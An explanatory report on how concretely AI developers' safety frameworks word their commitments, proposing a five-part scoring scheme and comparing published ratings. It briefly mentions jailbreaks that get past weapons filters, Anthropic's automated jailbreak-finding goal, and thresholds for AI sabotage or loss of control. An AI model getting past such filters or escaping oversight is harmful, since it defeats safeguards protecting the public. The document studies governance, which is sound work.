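# How concrete are AI developers' plans for preventing harm?

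## What counts as a concrete plan, and which documents are judged?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish documents describing the severe harms those systems could cause and what the companies will do to prevent them. The harms they mention most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research and speed it up. Most of these documents began as voluntary commitments. Some passages express only a general wish to be careful, while others give a date and a measure that an outsider could look up. A statement is more concrete the more it specifies about what would oblige the developer to act, what the developer would do, who would do it, by when, and what evidence would show that it had not been done.

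Two statements about biological weapons show how much plans vary in concreteness. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, writes in its policy that "strict, proactive measures" become necessary once a model could facilitate biological threats. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes this wording in its collection of extracts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic made a much narrower statement in February 2026, which is preserved in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company runs filters that screen its models' conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it pays outsiders a "bug bounty" for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the filters. It wrote that by 1 January 2027 it would have an in-house method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined, and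 that it would judge this in a report comparing the two sets of findings.

A reader can predict from G42's phrase only that the company would do something. Almost any response, from an extra review meeting to cancelling the model, could pass for strict and proactive. G42 describes the dangerous ability more fully elsewhere in the same policy, for example as enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, but the response stays open. A reader could predict a particular piece of engineering and a particular report from Anthropic's goal, and could check for both on 2 January 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It had built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. Because the goal is worded exactly, a reader can also question that account, for example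 by asking whether the comparison covered chemical weapons too.

### The five elements

The *trigger* is the stated condition that obliges the developer to act. Anthropic's jailbreak goal hardly has one, since it applied from the day the company set it, whatever its models could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a trigger for the same harm, which is met when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic commits to maintaining a listed set of protections, or better ones, for models with that ability.

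The *action* is what the developer will then do. In the jailbreak goal, it is to build the method and write the comparison. The *responsible party* is the person or body that has to do it. The goal specifies only "we", but a Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the wider policy, so a reader can at least identify a responsible office. The *deadline* is 1 January 2027. The *test* is the evidence that would let an outsider establish that the developer had broken its word, and a commitment with such a test is falsifiable. The promised report serves as the test here, but it has an obvious weakness because Anthropic both writes it and decides whether its own findings are "more substantial in aggregate" than the hunters'.

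Even a good example is strong on some elements and thin on others, so it makes sense to look at each element separately. How tightly a statement binds the speaker is a separate question. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals on which it will grade itself, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. That may be right, but it is still easier to show that a developer missed a goal with a date and a measure than that it broke a commitment with neither.

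The most common reason a statement lacks substance is discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", which leaves the developer free not to act. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases that its listed commitments do not cover. A company could keep that promise by briefly considering a pause and then carrying on.

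### Safety frameworks and where they came from

The central documents are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025.

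In an earlier set of pledges, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, companies agreed to have experts attack their new models to find dangerous abilities ("red-teaming"), protect the model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish reports on significant new releases. These are real activities, but none of the eight items ties a finding to a consequence. If red-teamers found that a model could help build a weapon, the company had to publish its safety evaluations as far as it responsibly could, but it did not have to adopt any particular safeguard.

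Frameworks fill that gap with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The typical framework has an "if-then" form: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place, or hold the model back until it does. OpenAI's framework, in METR's extracts, has two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" for biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" when, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development.

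METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of the kind that September. The original version, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, matched levels of capability with the mitigations (measures to make a harm less likely or less severe) that each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Sixteen companies adopted the approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. According to the official record, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds for intolerable risk and the steps they would take if they reached them.

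An if-then commitment can still lack substance in either half. Under Amazon's framework, when evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". This includes a condition, an action and a responsible team, but doesn't specify what the team would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). Here the action is clear, but the trigger is a change of mind inside one company, which nobody outside can observe.

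In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe what a fully concrete plan would need. They work at SaferAI, a group that rates frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say a developer should first state its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It should then pair one measurable sign of danger with one measurable sign that the safeguards work, so that when the first reaches a given level, the second must reach a given level too. Finally, it should use a model of how the harm would come about to explain why meeting the required safeguard level keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. Without that explanation, even a clear threshold may be arbitrary.

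Anthropic has since moved partly away from the original form. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, keeps the thresholds but divides the response into steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and steps it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

### System cards, essays and joint pledges

A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a particular model, usually published at the model's release. A framework contains the rule, and the card contains the developer's finding on whether one model, at one time, has met the rule's condition. The two can seem to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. In the system card for its newest model, Claude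 Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain.

Zinner points out that both can be true. This is possible because, under the definition in version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The prospectus rests on what the company expects from future models, while the card is about a model it has already built. Someone who read only the card would have missed that the threshold had been met. To fill this gap, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover all its publicly deployed models and its overall assessment of risk.

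Executives' essays are looser, and much of their content is forecasts of what AI will or could do rather than plans for what the speaker will do. Amodei's essay contains both. He expects benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction "at least as incredible" as he once imagined, describes serious risks, proposes five principles for legislation, and discusses steps his company has taken by itself. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports one of these steps, which was to stop general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A commitment can therefore appear in an essay but not in the framework, and anyone who reads only frameworks will undercount commitments.

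Companies also continue to make joint pledges. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is more definite than the 2023 pledges about who answers to whom, but Mascellino reports no capability threshold or date. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

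### Why the wording matters now

Vagueness matters more now that frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can hold a company to its framework only if the text is specific enough for the company to violate. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks are so vague that it is hard to predict what companies will decide, assess whether their planned responses are adequate, or determine whether they have kept their commitments.

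The same companies are making large claims about benefits, some of them detailed. Anthropic (2026) writes in its annual *Public Benefit Report* that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day, and that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Basu writes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When companies describe benefits this precisely, the public has some reason to ask how precise their plans for preventing catastrophes are.

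### Sincerity, adequacy and conduct

A vague plan may sometimes be insincere, but developers can also have honest reasons to be vague. Anthropic states in version 3.4 that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds as a way to stay flexible while understanding of these risks is at an early stage. If a developer chooses a test two years ahead, the test may no longer measure anything useful by the time it is needed. Stelling and colleagues see the same uncertainty as a reason to be more specific. They argue that developers should specify safeguards beforehand because dangerous abilities may appear without warning, and that an explicit risk tolerance makes it visible when a company later lowers its standards.

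Both sides have a point about triggers and actions, but immature science is a much weaker reason for being vague about the other elements. A company can name the person who decides, or set a date for publishing the result, without knowing which evaluation will matter. Anthropic does some of both in the same policy where it cites uncertainty.

A precise plan can also be a bad one. Suppose a developer promised that within an hour of a model's passing a stated test for help with biological weapons, its head of security would post a warning on the login page and log the time in public. That promise has all five elements but would make nobody safer. A real and more serious example is Anthropic's rule for models it uses internally. The company will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks of sabotage or runaway research well beyond those it has already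 analysed in public. The rule is definite, but it only requires publication, so a company could comply fully while still running the model internally. Other parts of the policy deal with safeguards. Whether those safeguards would hold against a capable attacker is a question of adequacy, which takes knowledge of the threat to answer. Concreteness takes less expertise to judge because it depends mostly on a plan's wording.

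Companies may do less or more than their documents say. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documented commitments they studied may not reflect actual practice, and the worry is usually that companies do less. Anthropic did more when it paused in November 2026, because it had written in its July policy only that it would strongly consider pausing. Readers could not have predicted the pause from that sentence, or used it to object if the company had released its next model on schedule.

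## How can the concreteness of a promise be scored?

Most readers would agree that G42's "strict, proactive measures" are vaguer than Anthropic's dated goal for finding jailbreaks, but there would be less agreement about the hundreds of passages in between. Measuring how much more concrete one framework is than another requires a shared rule for giving each passage a number. If the rule is good, two readers working separately will give a passage roughly the same number. Researchers who study elections, company accounts, climate reports and treaties have written such rules for their own documents, and each rule defines vagueness differently.

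### How other fields measure vagueness

Political scientists who study election pledges use a yes-or-no rule. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) counts a statement as a pledge only if it commits the party to an action or outcome that someone could later check. "We will cut income tax to 20 per cent" qualifies, but "we will build a fairer society" does not. Coders then judge whether the party fulfilled each pledge fully, partly or not at all. The rule let the researchers compare more than 20,000 pledges from twelve countries, but it excludes vague statements from the score. A party that kept nine of its ten testable pledges has a 90 per cent record, however many vague statements it also made.

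Research on climate disclosure keeps the vague statements in. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives...*, trained a language model to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and sort them into specific and non-specific. Their "cheap talk index" is a simple share:

cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

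A company with 20 commitments, of which 14 are non-specific, scores 14/20, or 0.70. But a company can improve its score without making any of its vague promises more specific. If this company added ten precise promises about office lighting, its score would fall to 14/30, or 0.47.

Accounting researchers have tried to do without judgements about commitments altogether. Companies listed in the United States must describe the main risks they face in their annual reports, and the regulator has long complained that many of these descriptions would fit any company. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the problem with a formula that software can apply to thousands of reports:

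specificity = specific names and figures ÷ all words in the risk section

The numerator counts items in seven categories: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. One of their example sentences, "Our firm has borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft", has two such items in seven words, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29. Their vague version, "Our firm has borrowed some amount of money from a supplier", scores 0/11.

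To check the formula against human judgement, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 95 risk sections and received 94 ratings. The average rating rose steadily from the sections the software scored lowest to those it scored highest. For individual sections the correlation was 0.51, so the formula accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise in individual students' opinions. The measure does capture something that matters to investors, since share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when its risk section was more specific. Hope and colleagues also found that companies with high research spending, which have more to lose by informing competitors, wrote less specifically. AI developers also spend heavily on research, so commercial secrecy may explain some of their vagueness too.

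A single score would hide the differences between three qualities that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) use to describe international agreements in *The Concept of Legalization*. These are obligation (how firmly a rule binds), precision (how clearly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (how far the parties have given someone else the power to interpret and apply it). Each can be high while the others are low. Amazon's promise that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" is firm but imprecise. Anthropic's jailbreak goal is precise, but the company says it is not a hard commitment. Neither text gives an outside body the power to decide whether the company has complied.

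Computer scientists have begun to automate the scoring of promises. PromiseEval, a 2025 competition for language-processing software, used passages from companies' sustainability reports in five languages. The software had to decide whether a passage contained a promise, whether the company offered supporting evidence, how clearly the evidence related to the promise, and when a reader could check the outcome. The last question is close to scoring a deadline. PromiseEval has no label for what triggers a promise or who is responsible for it. Scoring safety frameworks requires both, because many of their promises depend on a model reaching some level of ability and on somebody deciding that it has.

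### A coding procedure for safety frameworks

A coder, a reader who applies written scoring rules, must first choose the unit to score. A whole framework is too large because it mixes firm duties with background, and even a paragraph can contain a "will" and a "may" that deserve different scores. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, uses the single commitment as the unit. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly.

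The coder then extracts every commitment from the document. Under Zhu's rule, a sentence qualifies if its grammatical subject is the developer or a role inside it, and if it either contains a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may" or describes a current practice. Conditional commitments such as "If X, we will Y" count. Descriptions of the risks, definitions, other people's duties and reports of past tests do not. Applied literally, the rule would miss sentences such as "mitigations may be updated", whose subject is the mitigations. Zhu codes a sentence of that kind anyway, which is sensible because a developer could otherwise keep commitments out of the count by writing in the passive voice. A better rule would include any sentence in which the developer clearly has to act.

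Next, the coder gives each commitment 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the five elements.

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No condition | A condition that depends on the developer's judgement | A condition outsiders would read alike, or a duty that always applies |
| Action | None, or only "appropriate measures" | A kind of action, with its content left open | An act a reader could recognise once done |
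| Responsible party | Nobody, or "we" | A loosely described body, or one whose general role appears elsewhere in the document | A named office or body with this task |
| Deadline | None | "Promptly", "periodically" | A date or a countable interval |
| Test | Only the developer could tell | Outsiders get some evidence, but the developer selects or judges it | Evidence outsiders can obtain would settle the matter |

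Anthropic's jailbreak goal would get 8 out of 10 on this scale. It loses one point because only the wider policy identifies the responsible party, and another because Anthropic judges the test itself. G42's phrase, taken alone, would get one point, for its trigger.

The verb goes on a separate ladder. Zhu's version has four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a practice described in the present tense
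2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Using the ladder reveals differences that a casual reader would miss. The South Korean internet company NAVER (2024) wrote in its first safety framework that its "goal" was to evaluate its most capable AI systems quarterly, which belongs on the second rung. Its press release described the same systems as "assessed every three months", which belongs on the first. Anyone who scored only the press release would have credited NAVER with a firmer promise than the one in its framework.

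Finally, the coder adds up the points for each commitment and summarizes the document. The simplest summary is the average total out of ten, along with the share of commitments on each rung of the verb ladder. SaferAI's raters, Stelling and colleagues, instead judge each framework as a whole against 65 weighted criteria. Any single figure hides choices about what matters most, so a coder should also publish the average for each element.

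### Two clauses scored

NAVER's clause and one from Google DeepMind show how the points work. The scores are illustrative, and another reader could defend slightly different ones.

NAVER's sentence concerns the risk of losing control of AI systems. The company states the quarterly goal, then adds that it will assess the systems before the three months are up "when performance is seen to have increased six times". The two commitments use different verbs, so they get separate scores.

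The quarterly evaluation gets 2 for its trigger, which is the calendar, and 2 for its deadline. It gets 1 for action, because the clause says NAVER would evaluate the systems for loss-of-control risk but doesn't specify the tests or what would follow from a bad result. It also gets 1 for the responsible party. Elsewhere in the framework, NAVER describes a centre that discusses risks, a working group that chooses which issues to raise with the board, and the board, which makes the final decisions, but it doesn't assign this evaluation to any of them. The test gets 0, because NAVER did not promise to publish the dates or results, so an outsider could not have known if it had skipped a quarter.

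2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6

The sixfold rule loses a point on its trigger because NAVER did not define what kind of performance has to increase sixfold or which model to measure the increase from. It suggested only that the amount of computing "can serve as an indicator". The deadline still gets 2 because the current three-month term sets an outer limit.

1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5

The second clause comes from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and concerns models that have reached a dangerous level of ability and are already in use. The company writes a safety case for such models, arguing that it has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. After release, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", meaning by what the company learns from watching the model in use. The next sentence is firmer, stating that any material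 change to a safety case "will" go to "the appropriate governance function" for review.

The trigger for updating gets 1 because monitoring is a real source of information, but somebody has to decide that a change is necessary. The action also gets 1, though a strict coder might give it 0, because an "update" could strengthen the safeguards, relax them or correct a typo. Google DeepMind specifies no responsible party, deadline or test.

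1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2

The duty to submit material updates to "the appropriate governance function" scores 1 for its trigger, because the company decides what is material. It scores 2 for its action, because sending a document to a review body is a definite act, and 1 for the body, which is only loosely described. The duty has no deadline, and the review happens inside the company.

1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4

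| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Party | Deadline | Test | Total | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every three months | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | "goal" |
| Evaluate after a sixfold rise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | "will" |
| Update safety cases and mitigations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | "may" |
| Submit material updates for review | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | "will" |

NAVER's two commitments average (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, and Google DeepMind's average (2 + 4)/2 = 3. These scores cover only two short passages, so they don't show which company has the better framework. The zeros under "test" are at least as informative, because they mean an outsider could not have caught either company breaking any of the four commitments.

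The verb is better reported separately from the total, because combining them makes the ranking depend on the choice of multipliers. If the coder multiplies the points by 1 for "will", by 2/3 for a goal and by 1/3 for "may", the quarterly evaluation falls from 6 to 4 while the sixfold rule stays at 5, so their order reverses. Nothing in the documents justifies those particular multipliers, and a different set could keep the original order.

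Both companies have since changed the wording. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains neither the three-month interval nor the sixfold rule. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the relevant documents and mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", with information about incidents as one source. The sentence no longer includes the phrase about necessity but would still get 2 points.

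### Why splitting a commitment changes the result

Version 3.1 also shows why the choice of unit matters. The new sentence lists three things the company may update: its assessments of the remaining risk, its safety cases and its mitigations. A coder could count this as one commitment worth 2 points or as three commitments worth 2 points each.

Suppose a document contained only this sentence and the duty to submit material updates for review, which still gets 4. If the coder counts the list as one commitment, the average score is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and 50 per cent of the commitments are discretionary (they use "may"). If the coder counts it as three, the average falls to (2 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.5 and the discretionary share rises to 75 per cent, although the text is the same.

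Splitting can also raise a developer's score. If the company had listed three review bodies that "will" each receive the material updates, splitting that sentence would have raised the average. A developer who knew the rules could exploit this by breaking one firm promise into many small ones. The effect is also large in real data. One of Zhu's main results, the share of changes that companies did not clearly announce, drops from 64 to 49 per cent when Zhu counts by section instead of by commitment.

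One workable rule is to split a sentence only where its parts would get different scores or sit on different rungs. This keeps the three-part list together and separates NAVER's quarterly goal from its sixfold rule. The rule is slightly circular, because the coder has to think about scores while still choosing units. Calculating the result both ways, as Zhu does, helps show whether the conclusion holds.

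### What a word count misses

The accounting formula would be much quicker than this method but cannot replace it, as its results on the same documents show. NAVER's full sentence has 36 words and scores 2/36, or 0.056, if "quarterly" and "three-month" both count as times or dates. The sixfold threshold adds nothing to the score, because the seven categories include percentages and sums of money but not multiples.

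Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework ends with a list of two earlier versions and their dates. By a hand count, the list has 12 words and two dates, so it scores 2/12, or 0.167. That is three times the specificity score of NAVER's promise, even though the list contains no commitments.

Hope and colleagues wanted to know how much investors learn about a company's risks, not how committed the company is to addressing them. For that purpose, a supplier's name is useful even if the company promises to do nothing about the supplier. But that kind of detail can mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of a plan. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports controlled experiments in which specific names and quantities made people more willing to invest when the text concerned the causes of a risk, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. If readers of safety frameworks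 react similarly, a detailed account of how AI might help someone build a weapon could reassure them even if the developer's planned response is vague.

Lists of safeguards create a similar problem for human coders. Google DeepMind says its safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of ability "may include measures such as" six items, among them user verification and bug bounties. The company could drop any of the six and still comply, even though the passage looks detailed. Zhu counts items after "including" as part of the commitment and treats items after "such as" or "for example" as illustrations. Under this rule, the six safeguards only indicate what kind of action to expect, which is worth 1 point at most.

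### Would another reader give the same score?

If two coders score the same passages independently, the obvious check is how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, though, because coders who choose the same answer nearly every time will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

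Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Krippendorff usually advises relying on scores with an alpha of at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80, and setting aside anything lower.

Suppose two coders read 20 commitments and decide whether each one has a deadline. They both answer yes for nine, both answer no for nine, and disagree about two. The observed disagreement is 2/20, or 0.10. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 40 (20 yes and 20 no) differ, which is 2 × (20/40) × (20/39), or 0.513. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.513, or about 0.81, which is just good enough.

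Now suppose nearly all the commitments have deadlines. The coders both answer yes for 17, both answer no for one, and again disagree about two, so they still agree on 90 per cent of them. The 40 answers now consist of 36 yeses and four noes, and the chance that two drawn at random will differ is only 2 × (36/40) × (4/39), or 0.185. Alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.185, or about 0.46.

In one check on disputed passages in Zhu's data, two sets of codes agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a change was material, meaning that it altered what a commitment requires. Alpha was only 0.43, because almost all the passages contained material changes. The sample included too few exceptions to show whether the coders could recognise one, so the low alpha doesn't prove that they were careless. Safety frameworks are likely to cause the same problem for the test element, where most commitments may get 0, so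 a coder should add passages that seem to deserve a 1 or a 2.

With three possible scores, a version of alpha can also account for how far apart the coders' scores are. One common version squares the distance, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1. This suits the five elements, since a named body differs less importantly from a loosely described one than from no body at all.

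### When language models do the coding

Language models make it practical to score every version of every framework several times. Zhu used a Claude model to help with a first pass through 710 passages from twelve pairs of framework versions. The model had to quote the text behind each code, and Zhu checked 2,130 of these quoted fields against the documents. This check guards against invented quotations, but not against the model misreading a sentence it quoted accurately.

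Repeating the coding with the same model gave stable results on the easier questions. Three fresh runs agreed on whether a change was material with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94. Alpha was lower, at 0.76 to 0.80, on the hardest question, which was whether the company's own account had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty passages. On the hardest question, they agreed with each other at 0.79 but with Zhu's final codes at only 0.59 and 0.60, which is too low even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change had been announced fully or partly.

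High agreement between models is weaker evidence than high agreement between people who work separately, because the models can all make the same mistake. Models from one company may interpret text in similar ways, and repeated runs of a single model certainly do. Zhu's coders were all Anthropic models, and Anthropic's policy was among the documents they coded. The results show no sign of favouritism, but adding models from other developers would be an easy precaution.

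Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Zhu reviewed the 249 passages where any of the three runs had differed from the existing codes, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and revised many of the codes. Across all 710 passages, agreement on the announcement question rose from about 0.70 to about 0.85. Much of that rise came from changing the codes Zhu had measured the models against, so it shows that Zhu and the models had come to read the rules alike.

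No human other than Zhu coded these passages, so the scores have not been compared with other people's. Zhu cites one study in which ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd workers, and another that found accuracy varies so much between tasks that each new use needs its own check against human labels. Zhu has published the fifty-passage sample with its instructions so that other people can score it and see how far they agree.

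## How do published ratings score the safety frameworks as a whole?

Most published ratings give one grade to a whole framework or company instead of scoring commitments one at a time, which is slow. In the most detailed rating of the frameworks themselves, the highest score was 34 per cent of the available points and the median was 18 per cent. Other ratings rank the same companies differently, mainly because raters give different weight to definite wording, breadth, and the safety work a company has already done.

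### A rubric and a checklist

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Only four companies had published frameworks at the time. Two criteria concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it: credibility, which depends on the evidence behind the company's choices, and robustness to uncertainty. Three concern whether the company will follow it: how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff who implement the framework have the power to do so. The last two are transparency and scrutiny by outsiders.

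Only the transparency criterion directly covers whether outsiders can understand what the commitments entail. A vague framework might even score better on feasibility, since a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" is very easy to keep. Alaga and colleagues did not weight the criteria or grade any real frameworks (the grades in their paper are samples). They suggested using the rubric in surveys of outside researchers, in studies where experts grade, discuss and grade again, and in audits with access to confidential information. They expected graders to have trouble telling the six grades apart.

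METR records which of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development, but doesn't judge how good the frameworks are. The December 2025 entries add up to 89 out of a possible 108, or 82 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements. Someone who saw only this checklist could easily conclude that most frameworks were nearly complete and that these six were equally good.

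### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks on how fully they address each of 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification* covers which dangers the company looks for and how it thinks they would come about.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers the risk tolerance, the thresholds, and how strong the safeguards must be at each threshold.
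- *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of models and safeguards over time.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who checks the decisions, and what the company discloses.

A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework never mentions the subject, 10 means it barely acknowledges it, 50 means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. In the middle of the scale, judging that a framework addresses something "moderately" rather than "partially" changes the score by 25 points.

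A framework scores lower for discretionary language such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments such as "we will". On some criteria, a company can make up for soft wording by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

One researcher gave the initial scores for the first three dimensions and another for governance, and two more then reviewed everything. For each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), the team published the quotations it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. This makes the rating unusually easy to challenge. But the team revised scores until few disagreements remained, a process that doesn't measure how often independent readers agree.

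A company's overall score is the average of its four dimension scores. Anthropic's, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49)/4, or 34 per cent.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
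| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| NAVER | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The six companies that cover every element on METR's checklist score from 18 to 34 per cent here. Some of them say much more about those elements than others do.

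A high score on a criterion doesn't guarantee a concrete commitment. Google DeepMind's sentence that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary" earned 2 points out of 10 on the five-element scale. Stelling and colleagues quote the same sentence when they give the company 75 per cent, the highest score of the twelve, for monitoring whether its safeguards still work. They had lowered the score when Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may", but they gave credit because no other company referred to this kind of monitoring so explicitly. Both scores are defensible, because the 75 per cent mostly reflects whether the company addresses the subject, while the 2 out of 10 reflects how firmly the sentence commits the company.

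### A framework made of the best clauses

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical framework that combined the best published provisions. For each criterion, they took the highest score any of the twelve companies earned, then applied the usual weights. Cohere came last overall but contributes the top score for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

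The composite scores 47 per cent for identification, 28 for analysis, 54 for treatment and 75 for governance:

(47 + 28 + 54 + 75)/4 = 51

The 28 looks too low. It is exactly OpenAI's own score for analysis, and the composite could only equal that if no other company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in the dimension. In fact Meta did better on risk tolerance and G42 did better on how secure a model must be at each threshold. The study's appendix gives the best available scores as 23 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, which carries 35 per cent of the weight, and 48 per cent for putting the tolerance into practice, which carries the other 65:

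0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48 = 39

Correcting the composite's analysis score from 28 to 39 per cent raises its overall score from 51 to about 54 per cent. That change is small, but the correction weakens an argument the researchers base on the lower figure. The median framework scores 17 per cent for analysis, only 11 points below the published composite, and they suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. In governance the gap is 55 points, which they attribute to developers not adopting methods that banks and nuclear plants have used for years. With the corrected score, the gap for analysis is 22 points. It is still the smallest of the four gaps, so the contrast remains but is weaker.

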